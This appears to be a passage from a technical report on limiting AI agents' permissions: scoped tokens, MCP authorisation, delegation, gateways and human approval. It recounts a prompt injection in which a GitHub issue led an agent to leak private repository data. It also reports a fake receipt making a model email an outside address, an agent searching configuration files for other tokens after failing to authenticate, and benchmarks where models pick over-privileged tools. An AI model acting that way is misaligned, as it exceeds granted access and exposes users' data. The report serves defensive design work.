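If the agent tries to pay $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from those tasks. It stopped all 634 calls by referring them to the user. All 100 tasks ran without interruption when their descriptions gave every detail, but only 71 did with their original wording. The other 29 left something for the agent to look up or decide, such as which Slack channels a new colleague would need.

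The bank's clerk would probably face many such questions. The agent often has to read an invoice to learn which order it refers to, and PAuth can't verify a value that a language model has extracted from a document. Every service that uses PAuth also has to see the text of the task, which could be a problem if a hospital's task names a patient.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) summarises a study in which general-purpose frontier models, when predicting the permissions a task needed, left out some necessary ones and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter would fix the excess permissions but not the missing ones.

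For the invoice agent, the bank could combine these methods. The owners would set an upper limit on access that they can justify to an auditor, and software would narrow it for each task. Even if the software predicted a task's needs wrongly, the agent could not exceed the limit. The log of past use would help correct both the limit and the permissions for each task.

### Counting over-grants and under-grants

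Suppose the bank gives the invoice agent every permission in the accounts-payable role. The bank weights each permission 1, 2 or 3, with 3 for the most dangerous. It then tries a model that predicts a smaller set of permissions for checking one supplier's invoices.

| Permission | Weight | Does the task need it? | Role-wide grant | Predicted task grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
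| Read purchase orders | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read matching scripts | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change matching scripts | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Read supplier bank details | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Email suppliers | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Make web requests | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Read the team's wiki | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total weight | 15 | 4 | 15 | 3 |

The role-wide grant has five over-grants, with a combined weight of 11, and no under-grants. The task grant has one over-grant, the wiki, with a weight of 1. It also has one under-grant. The agent can't read the purchase orders, so it can't do the job.

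The task grant removes 12 of the 15 points (80%), while a perfect grant would remove only 11 (73%). The task grant is faulty but scores higher because the measure also counts the removal of a permission that the task needs. A figure for exposure removed therefore means little without the number of under-grants.

The weights also depend on how much the person assigning them knows. Changing a script deserves a 3 only because of the nightly payment job, and someone who looked only at the repository might have given it a 1. The agent will need permission to change the script when a supplier redesigns its invoices, but task grants let the bank withhold that permission on all other days.

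### A test on one synthetic company

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used the same 3/2/1 weighting in a larger test. The data, from Noyan's earlier paper *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, consists of 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. A language model generated the tasks, and an expert who labelled them independently agreed almost completely with the original labels. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight a weight of 2 and three a weight of 1, so an agent that holds all 15 has an exposure of 31.

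Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict each task's permissions from its description, and tested it on the other 100. The baseline agent held all 15 permissions for every task.

| Method | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department's role limit | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction in exposure. Adding the role limit cut exposure by another 0.2 points, but only by removing a permission that the task needed in two cases, so the addition was a net loss. Few companies would give every agent every permission, so the role limit is a fairer baseline than unrestricted access. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role limit.

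Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using such a system to block access in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission (an under-grant), and average precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needed, should be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. A stricter setting of the classifier raised the share of tasks with an under-grant to 27%, and the most generous setting lowered it only to 16%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model tested for comparison, had under-grants on 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but it had over-grants on 42%, while the classifier had over-grants on 23% at the same setting.

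Some of the errors came from the list of permissions. One permission, to read databases, accounted for 34% of the weighted over-granting. It covers both harmless and sensitive data, so a model that grants it for a harmless lookup also exposes the sensitive data. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier.

Noyan also tried rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules removed nothing further when applied after the classifier. When applied to the role limits alone, they cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of these tasks needed only one permission of the pair but were blocked because the department's role included both.

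Results from one synthetic company are enough to show that task grants can remove far more access than role limits and that they also make some tasks fail, but a bank can't use them to predict its own percentages. Noyan tested the classifier on the same six departments it was trained on, so it may have overfitted to their patterns of work. All the tasks were legitimate, so it's unknown how the classifier would handle a description written to trick it. The test also used only 100 tasks, which gives a wide 95% confidence interval around the 21%, from roughly 14% to 30%, though all of it is above the 10% limit.

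### When no single grant is smallest

The idea of a minimum grant assumes that each task has a single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this assumption against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu calls one grant smaller than another only if the larger grant allows everything the smaller one does, and more. A grant is minimal for a task if no smaller one would be enough. Two grants can both be minimal, because each may allow something the other doesn't.

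An agent that needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either of two scopes. The "bigquery" scope allows 286 operations across 10 services, and 144 of them change something. The "cloud-platform.read-only" scope allows 565 operations across 27 services, but only 61 of them change anything by Xu's count, which relies on the type of web request. Someone worried about damage would choose the read-only scope, while someone worried about a leak would choose "bigquery". MiniScope usually minimizes the number of operations, so it would pick "bigquery", which has more power to change data, without anyone having weighed the two risks.

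Xu found no single smallest grant for 29.8–33.3% of tasks, depending on the type of authorisation, on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services. The figure for Google's services was 3.2%. Xu built the tasks by grouping operations on the same resource, so these rates describe the permission tables rather than how often working agents encounter the problem.

A risk score often doesn't settle which of two sufficient permissions to grant. An app that needs to list and create permission grants on Microsoft Graph can use Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 endpoints, or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at 4, the top of its scale. Xu also compared grants by the number of operations, changes and services they cover, and by whether they include administrative functions. Two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite order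 for 28.7% of the competing pairs on Google, and for 15.7–23.4% in the two main types of authorisation on Microsoft Graph.

When Xu offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger grants, they chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. The 2025 models tested by Zhu and colleagues did far worse, although they had to compose a grant, which is harder than picking from a list of sufficient ones. But in 22.1% of the decisions, Xu's models chose a grant when another option was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

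Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. An auditor who tests for "minimum access" may find that two different grants both qualify, so the auditor should ask the bank which grants it considered, what else each would have allowed, and why it chose the one it did.

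## Issuing credentials that carry the limits

The bank has worked out that checking one supplier's invoices requires permission to read the invoices, the purchase orders and the matching scripts. That list has no effect until the bank issues credentials that enforce it. The bank has to decide whose identity the agent uses, how precisely the credential states its scope, where it works and who can present it, how long it lasts, and what a second agent receives if the first passes work to it.

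### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest option is to let the agent act as the clerk who asked for the check. The agent can then open only what the bank's systems already let the clerk open, and its access can end when the clerk leaves. Personal tokens on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, work this way. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token becomes inactive once its owner loses access to the resource.

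A clerk who has worked in four departments may still hold permissions from all of them, and an agent using the clerk's credentials gets every one. The logs also record the agent's actions under the clerk's name. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on an October 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells access-management software. Only 36% of IT respondents said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

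A shared service account suits jobs that run with no user present, such as an overnight check. It keeps working when staff leave, and even old systems usually accept one. But if five agents share the account, it needs the combined permissions of all five, so each agent gets permissions it doesn't need. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets among agents destroys accountability and makes revocation slow, because the bank can't cut off one misbehaving agent without stopping the other four.

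The remaining choice is to give the agent its own identity and link it to a user. NIST recommends this and names the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) as one standard that can support it. A SPIFFE server checks facts about a running program, such as which machine it is on and which account started it, then issues it a short-lived certificate or token containing its name. The agent can use this to prove what it is without a stored password, but SPIFFE doesn't determine what the agent may do, so the bank still has to attach permissions to the name.

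The agent and the user have separate identities, so each can carry its own limits. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* sets the broadest limits on the agent's role, the limits for a single task on a temporary credential, and the user's limits at the resource. Suppose the agent's role covers all invoices but no bank details, and a clerk handles only suppliers A to F. When working for that clerk, the agent can read only invoices from suppliers A to F, without bank details, even if the clerk is allowed to see those details.

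This takes more work than the other two choices. Each system has to recognise both the agent and the user, but many recognise only one. An overnight job has no user, so the bank has to link it to a named owner. The bank also has to decide whether each run of the agent needs a new identity. Microsoft advises keeping the identity stable and making the permissions expire. This seems right, because reviewers can follow the name "invoice agent" for years, while each run's credentials last only as long as its job. If a system can't handle a linked identity, the next best choice is a service account used by only one agent.

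### How finely the credential states its scope

An OAuth scope is usually a short string such as "orders.read". Most modern services accept scopes, and a reviewer can compare twenty of them with an agent's job in a few minutes. But the service's developers choose the strings in advance, so the bank can't restrict a token to one supplier unless they defined a scope for that.

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an extension to OAuth, use a structured description instead. The invoice agent could request access to purchase orders like this:

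```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase_orders",
    "locations": ["urn:bank:order-database"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["price", "quantity"],
    "supplier": "4471",
    "ordered_between": ["2026-09-01", "2026-12-04"]
  }]
}
```

The first four fields come from the standard, and the bank defined the last two for this type of request. The authorisation server checks the request against the bank's policy and issues a token with the details it approves. When the agent looks up an order, the database has to compare the order's supplier and date with those in the token and return only the price and quantity.

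If the database's developers implemented only the check on "read", the agent can read every order, whatever other limits the token carries. An auditor who examines only the token would miss this.

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) is worth the effort when access should depend on particular values, such as the payee and amount of a transfer or the patient whose record an agent opens. A bank using it has to design a type for each kind of request. Reviewers can't read thousands of one-off grants, so they have to review the policy that produces them. For a service that holds nothing sensitive, ordinary scopes are easier to run and check. On AWS, a session policy can similarly narrow a role's permissions for one task without a new role.

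### Where a token works and who can present it

An audience restriction names the system that a token is for, and other systems must refuse the token. Without this restriction, an agent conveniently needs only one token for every system in the bank, but any system that receives the token could use it at the others. An attacker who took over the order database, for example, could use the tokens that agents send there to open the invoice store.

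For servers that use the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a connecting program to name the server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject tokens meant for any other. It also notes that tokens carry this restriction only if the authorisation server supports it, so a bank that buys an MCP product has to check its own authorisation server too.

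An MCP server that calls another service must obtain a separate token for that service and may not forward the one it received. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding can bypass checks such as rate limits, and that the second service's logs may attribute the request to the wrong source. A program that connects to an MCP server also has its own credentials, which identify it to an authorisation server. Since its July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has forbidden programs from reusing these credentials with a different authorisation server.

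An audience restriction doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen bearer token at the right system. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) does, by tying the token to a key:

1. The application that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each request, the application signs a short message that gives the address, the type of request and the time.
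4. The service verifies the signature and checks that the key matches the fingerprint.

Someone who copies a DPoP token from a log can't produce the signature needed to use it. DPoP doesn't protect against prompt injection, though, because the application signs whatever call the model generates.

Bearer tokens are simpler and far more widely supported, and MCP's current rules call for them. They may be good enough when a token lasts five minutes and only reads invoices. A token that can release payments or open patient records justifies the extra work of proof of possession. If the system doesn't support proof of possession, the bank can at least restrict where requests come from. AWS, for instance, can refuse a credential that arrives from outside an approved network.

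### How long access lasts

Suppose the invoice agent reads an invoice, looks up the order and emails the result to the clerk. Once it has finished with the invoice, it no longer needs permission to read invoices, but a malicious instruction that arrives later could still make use of it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, call this privilege creep: a permission remains usable after the last step that justified it. They measure it by counting the leftover permissions at each step and adding up the counts:

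leftover access = Σ |(Aₜ \ Fₜ) ∩ Hₜ|

Here Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use at step t, Fₜ is the set it needs at that step or later, and Hₜ is the set it needed at earlier steps.

If the invoice agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two more than it needs at each of the three steps, for a total excess of 6. Half of this comes from permissions granted before they are needed, and half from permissions kept after they are needed. If the agent receives each permission at first use and keeps it, the excess is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, all from permissions kept too long. If the bank also removes each permission after its step, the excess is 0.

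Yu and colleagues applied this count to 12 invented workflows in file storage, communication and cloud operations, each with four to seven steps. They replayed the same steps under four policies and averaged the results.

| Policy | Total excess | Leftover part | Permissions still held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available in that field of work | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| All the task's permissions from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
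| Each permission from first use, then kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission for its step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the agent to the task's permissions removed most of the excess access, but neither that nor granting permissions later reduced the access left over after the task ended. A bank that has carefully worked out what each task needs therefore still has to end the access when the task is done.

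The researchers then let a small language model, Qwen2 7B, choose the actions in one simulated email task, which was to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the approved reply had gone out, the model received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 runs that included the receipt. The message went out in the nine runs where the model still had permission to send, but not in the three where that permission had expired. The model completed the legitimate task every time.

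The result of zero is a best case, because the researchers knew in advance which permission each step needed and when the model would last use it. Their workflows never return to an earlier permission, but an invoice agent may well reopen an invoice after seeing the order. The live test covered only one task and one small, old model. Expiry also wouldn't have helped against a fake instruction that arrived before the approved reply and changed its recipient, because the model still needed permission to send.

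Most systems end access after a fixed time. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose shorter limits for more powerful permissions. They divide 60 minutes by a weight of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, so an agent could hold read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. The agent can also give up a permission early. Otherwise, an hour-long token for a four-minute invoice check would stay valid for 56 minutes after the check ended.

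A short-lived token can expire partway through a job and leave an invoice half processed. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that agents may keep working long after the user's initial interaction. Refresh tokens solve this problem but can undo the benefit of a short lifetime. The bank can reduce this risk by having the authorisation server check that the task is still open before renewing a token. For programs that can't store a secret securely, such as an app on an employee's laptop, MCP also requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token regularly.

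The bank also needs a way to end access early, but cancelling a credential may not be enough. Some services verify a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it, so they may accept a cancelled token until it expires. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but take longer to end its session, so the agent may keep working in the meantime.

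In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. The figure is self-reported, and Delinea sells products for this problem, but it still suggests that many companies don't routinely use even the simplest form of expiry.

### Passing access to another agent

When one agent gives part of a job to another, the easiest method is to share its own token. The second agent then has all of the first one's access, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. Three alternatives give more control.

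Token exchange, another extension to OAuth, lets an agent trade its token for a new one. The new token can name the user and the agent now acting for them, and a chain of such entries can record every agent involved. The original token can also state who is allowed to act for the user. Token exchange suits companies that already run an OAuth server. The agent can request a smaller scope at each exchange, but Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that the standard doesn't determine a smaller scope for each new agent. If the bank's server has no rule for this, the fifth agent in a chain may have as much access as the first.

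When a request passes through several internal services, each one can often identify only the service that called it. A transaction token addresses this by travelling with the request as a short-lived, signed record of who started it and what it is for. The payment system could use the token to determine that a call began as a check of supplier 4471's invoices, and reject payments to anyone else. This works only among services that trust the same issuer and read the record.

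Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. The issuer signs the token with a secret key. To add a restriction, such as "only invoice 8812", the agent uses the current signature as the key for a new signature over the restriction, and then discards the old signature:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, restriction)

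HMAC is a standard function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The second agent can add restrictions to a macaroon but can't remove an existing one, because it would need the signature from before that restriction was added. The service knows the original secret, so it can recompute the chain of signatures and check every restriction. Macaroons suit agents that create many helpers quickly, but most business systems don't accept them.

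None of these formats determines what the second agent should get. Muruaga gives a rule for that. Each agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the actions it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the pairs of actions it must not combine (X). The delegated scope is:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that both scopes allow, and it inherits the forbidden combinations from both.

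Suppose the bank lets the invoice agent send email and adds a correspondence agent that handles the department's messages. The invoice agent may send a supplier a standard reminder, but not in a session where it has read records. It finds a wrong price and asks the correspondence agent to tell the clerk.

| | Invoice agent | Correspondence agent's role | Delegated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Invoices, purchase orders, scripts | Invoices, purchase orders, supplier register | Invoices, purchase orders |
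| Actions | Read, edit, email clerk, email supplier | Read, email clerk, email supplier, make web request | Read, email clerk, email supplier |
| Data classes | Prices, quantities | Prices, quantities, bank details | Prices, quantities |
| Forbidden pairs | Read + email supplier | Read + make web request | Both pairs |

On its own, the correspondence agent could read a purchase order and email it to a supplier. In this job it can't, because it inherits the invoice agent's restriction. Muruaga's system also carries over the record of earlier actions. The invoice agent has already read an invoice, so the correspondence agent can't email a supplier even if it reads nothing itself. It can still tell the clerk about the price. The ban on web requests has no effect here because the correspondence agent has lost that action anyway.

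The rule prevents access from growing along the chain, but access doesn't necessarily shrink. If both agents start with the whole accounts-payable role, the delegated scope is the whole role.

Muruaga tested a system that combines this rule with other checks, such as whether an action fits the declared task. Muruaga inserted a malicious call after the agent's first legitimate one to simulate an attacker in full control of the model. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks that send data out fell from 75–100% to 0%. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of malicious instructions, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the forbidden list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on whoever writes the list.

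The system was much weaker against attacks that need only one permitted action, and 60.4% of those in InjecAgent still succeeded. It also doesn't carry its record of earlier actions into a new session, so an attacker could read data in one session and send it out in the next. The share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person who approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions outright.

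### A GitHub token that is too broad, then too narrow

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server. The user signs in with a classic personal access token that has the "repo" scope, which GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines as full access to repositories, including private ones. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. This task requires two read-only tools on that repository, but the token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every repository the user can access.

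Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what an attacker could do when an agent has more access than its task requires. The security company set up a test account with a public repository and several private ones, and posted an issue with hidden instructions in the public one. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed the instructions, read the private repositories and published details from them, including the user's salary, in a proposed change to the public repository.

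A fine-grained token that could only read the public repository would have stopped this attack at two points, because the agent could not have opened the private repositories or published anything on GitHub. The hidden instructions would still have reached the model and could have caused harm through any other tool the agent had, such as email.

The user's next task might be to fix a failing build in the same repository, but the narrow token doesn't give write access to the code. The task after that may concern another repository. Fine-grained tokens also don't work with GitHub's Checks API, which reports build and test results, or across several organisations at once. After a few refusals, a busy developer is likely to go back to the classic token.

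Creating a new token by hand for each task isn't practical either, since GitHub allows each user only 50 fine-grained tokens. For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends a GitHub App. According to Parkinson and colleagues, such an app can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The company could then issue one token to read issues and another to change code, although someone or something would still have to approve the second. In the researchers' illustrative simulation, the agent reads the code to find the fault, obtains write access only when it has a fix, and gives it up six minutes later. If it had requested read and write access for 20 minutes at the start, it would have held write access more than three times as long.

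Limiting the tools that the agent sees is easier, but it achieves less. GitHub (2025) lets users load tools by name, so someone who needs two tools doesn't have to load two groups with 27 tools between them. The server also hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't allow (GitHub, 2026). With a fine-grained token, it shows all the tools and relies on GitHub's systems to refuse calls that the token doesn't permit. An auditor who counts visible tools could therefore conclude that the safer token gives more access. Hiding a tool doesn't change what the token permits, so an agent with a shell could still use a broad token to contact GitHub directly.

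### How the Model Context Protocol handles scopes

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, sets out how an agent's program obtains its scopes:

1. The program contacts a server without a token. The server refuses and should name the scopes that the request needs.
2. The program requests those scopes, or the server's whole published list if the server named none.
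3. If a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes.
4. The program requests a new token that covers both the scopes it requested before and the missing ones, and then tries the call again.

Incremental consent, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) added in its November 2025 revision, is better than asking for every permission at the start. But step 4 only adds scopes, so that a program doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. This leads to the third policy in the CreepScope table, in which the agent receives each permission at first use and then keeps it. An agent that edits one file in the morning can still edit files in the afternoon if its program keeps renewing the token.

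WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, gives an example in which a user grants an administrator scope when connecting a server. Three hours later, the agent calls a tool that deletes the production database, and the server accepts the call because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient. MCP has no standard way for the server to check whether the user still agrees.

MCP's security guidance recommends a small initial set of low-risk scopes and warns server developers against publishing every scope they have. When a call needs more access, it recommends that servers also request related scopes that programs often use together. Users then see fewer requests, but the program gets more access than the call needs. A bank that runs its own server can request only the scopes the call needs and have its authorisation server remove them when the task ends.

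The authorisation rules are also optional, and they apply only to servers accessed over the web. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent and communicates with it directly gets its credentials from its environment, often as a key in a settings file. The owner then has to restrict the permissions of the key itself.

### Systems with all-or-nothing keys

Some systems can't enforce any of these limits. A hospital's laboratory system may have a single key that opens every patient's results, never expires and can't be restricted by scope or user. The hospital can put a gateway in front of the system to hold the key, and give the agent a short-lived token that works only at the gateway. When the agent sends a request, the gateway checks the token, makes the call with the key and returns only the permitted part of the response.

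A gateway that forwards any query the agent writes hides the key but doesn't limit access. It is safer to offer a few fixed operations, such as "latest blood results for one patient", and to check each time that the patient is on the requesting nurse's ward. If an agent only needs to read data, the hospital could instead copy the necessary fields to a separate database every night and give the agent access only to that copy. The copy is easier to secure, but its results may be a day old.

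The gateway must also be the agent's only route to the laboratory system. Muruaga's guarantees depend on every call passing through a gateway, and Parkinson and colleagues warn that keys left inside tools can give an agent more authority than the organisation has accounted for. The hospital therefore has to remove the old key from any machine the agent can use and block direct network connections to the laboratory system. That system's logs will show every request under the gateway's name, so the gateway has to record which agent and nurse each request came from.

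The old key is as powerful as before, and an attacker who takes over the gateway can use it. AWS advises giving a gateway's own role only the access that the systems behind it require. A single gateway for the laboratory, the pharmacy and the payroll system would need very broad access, so the hospital would do better to run a separate gateway for each.

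## Deciding who may widen access during a task

When a supplier redesigns its invoices, the invoice agent needs write access to the matching scripts, which its usual credentials don't allow. The bank can trust the agent to judge when it needs more access, have a person decide each time, or write a policy in advance for software to apply.

### Trusting the agent

Trusting the agent means giving it both weaker and more powerful tools and relying on it to use the powerful ones only when it has to. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do so with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks released in June.

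Each task comes with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete it. In one task, the agent must change an employee's manager in the company's records. The low-privilege tools go through the normal HR process, with its checks and notifications. The high-privilege tools bypass it, for example by writing directly to the staff database. The low-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has up to five turns. Its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

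Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this much more likely. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but used one in 13 tasks after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

ToolPrivBench used only temporary faults, but denying an agent access can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about the company's coding agent, describes an incident in which an agent failed to authenticate partway through a task. It began searching configuration files and environment variables for other tokens instead of asking for permission.

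Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. They then trained models specifically to avoid these choices, starting with examples that compared the tools' permissions and treated a temporary error as a reason to retry. Next, they used reinforcement learning that gave the highest reward for finishing with low-privilege tools and the largest penalty for using a high-privilege tool without trying a weaker one. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell to 27.0%, still more than one task in four, with little change in its scores on general tests. A bank that rents a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it this way.

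*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models respect a limit they can read, using tasks that involved email, online shopping and files. For 600 requests, the models had to choose one of 20 skills. They failed 35.5–52.7% of the time, mostly by choosing a skill with more privilege than the request required. For another 1,543 requests, the models had to choose tools after receiving a skill whose document stated what the agent could and could not do. They failed 45.2–66.6% of the time. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details, the failure rate was 75.0–97.8%.

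FORTIS has strict scoring that counts any unnecessary tool, even a harmless one, or an empty answer as a failure. Nobody told the models to prefer low privileges. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate in ToolPrivBench, failed 40.3% of the skill choices and 56.8% of the tool choices in FORTIS. A bank therefore can't assume that a model with a good score on one benchmark will show restraint with the bank's own tools. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice, so something outside the model has to enforce them.

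### Telling the agent how powerful its tools are

Agents might choose tools better if the descriptions showed how much power each tool had. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 ToolPrivBench tasks on eight models in October under five conditions. In some, each tool's description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 9/10". In others, the model was instructed to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level after an error. A control condition added an irrelevant label giving the tool's typical response time.

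These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model on which the labels made the most difference.

| What the model received | Made an over-privileged choice | Used a high-privilege tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant label | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege label | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
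| Privilege label and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege label cut over-privileged choices by 19.3 percentage points, but it mostly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. Each low-privilege tool failed only on its first call, so a retry would have worked. In one task, the model with labels tried each of the three low-privilege tools once and then used a high-privilege one, which the benchmark doesn't count as over-privileged. When the model also had the instruction, it retried the first tool and finished safely.

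The rise from 18.8% to 51.1% was the largest gain in the study, but GPT-5.2 finished 68.9% of tasks safely with the instruction alone. Five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of tasks safely even in their best condition. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually stopped after three errors and reported them. That counts as an unfinished task in the study, but a bank might well prefer it.

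Hospitals have little reason to expect models to be much more careful with medical work. Without labels or instructions, the eight models made over-privileged choices an average of 24% of the time on healthcare tasks, compared with 27% overall.

Labels and an instruction are easy to add, so the bank should use both, but it should write the labels itself. In a smaller test, the labels kept most of their effect when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. So imperfect labels can still help, but a model may also follow a false label from a malicious supplier. Newer models may do better than those in these studies. Until there is evidence that they do, the bank shouldn't rely on the agent's restraint by giving it standing permission to edit payment scripts.

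### Asking a person

Anthropic's March post about Claude Code says users approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Researchers cite this figure, but the post doesn't give the number of prompts or the period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the rate at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

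Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers believed they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic published the result to support its automated alternative. Even so, human approval is a weak control if reviewers miss most of the obviously dangerous commands.

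When agents ask for approval too often, users can start clicking "allow" by reflex, and their approval no longer provides the accountability it was meant to. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares such agents to attackers who send one login notification after another until the victim approves one.

Users may also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

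Better prompts could help with the second problem. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that prompts show an action's consequences and whether the user can reverse it. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, a clerk who refuses one edit to a script may soon have to consider a slightly different one.

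Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people decide better when they set rules before the work starts. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

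The people who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0. But their block rate for excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than the model's. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 went ahead because a person approved them.

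This weakens the argument that people will pay more attention if an agent asks less often. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts, but fewer prompts were clearly not enough.

It still makes sense to ask a person about rare, irreversible actions. If the bank can undo an agent's mistake, someone can correct it later, so interrupting the work gains little. But nobody can reliably recover a payment to a fraudster or take back a published patient record, so a delay is worthwhile there even if the reviewer catches only some of the mistakes. People also seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to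 production systems.

Whether an action can be undone depends on what happens next. A clerk can easily undo a change to a matching script at noon, but not after the nightly job has used the script to pay someone. A useful prompt would show the clerk the changed lines, the suppliers affected and the time of the next payment run.

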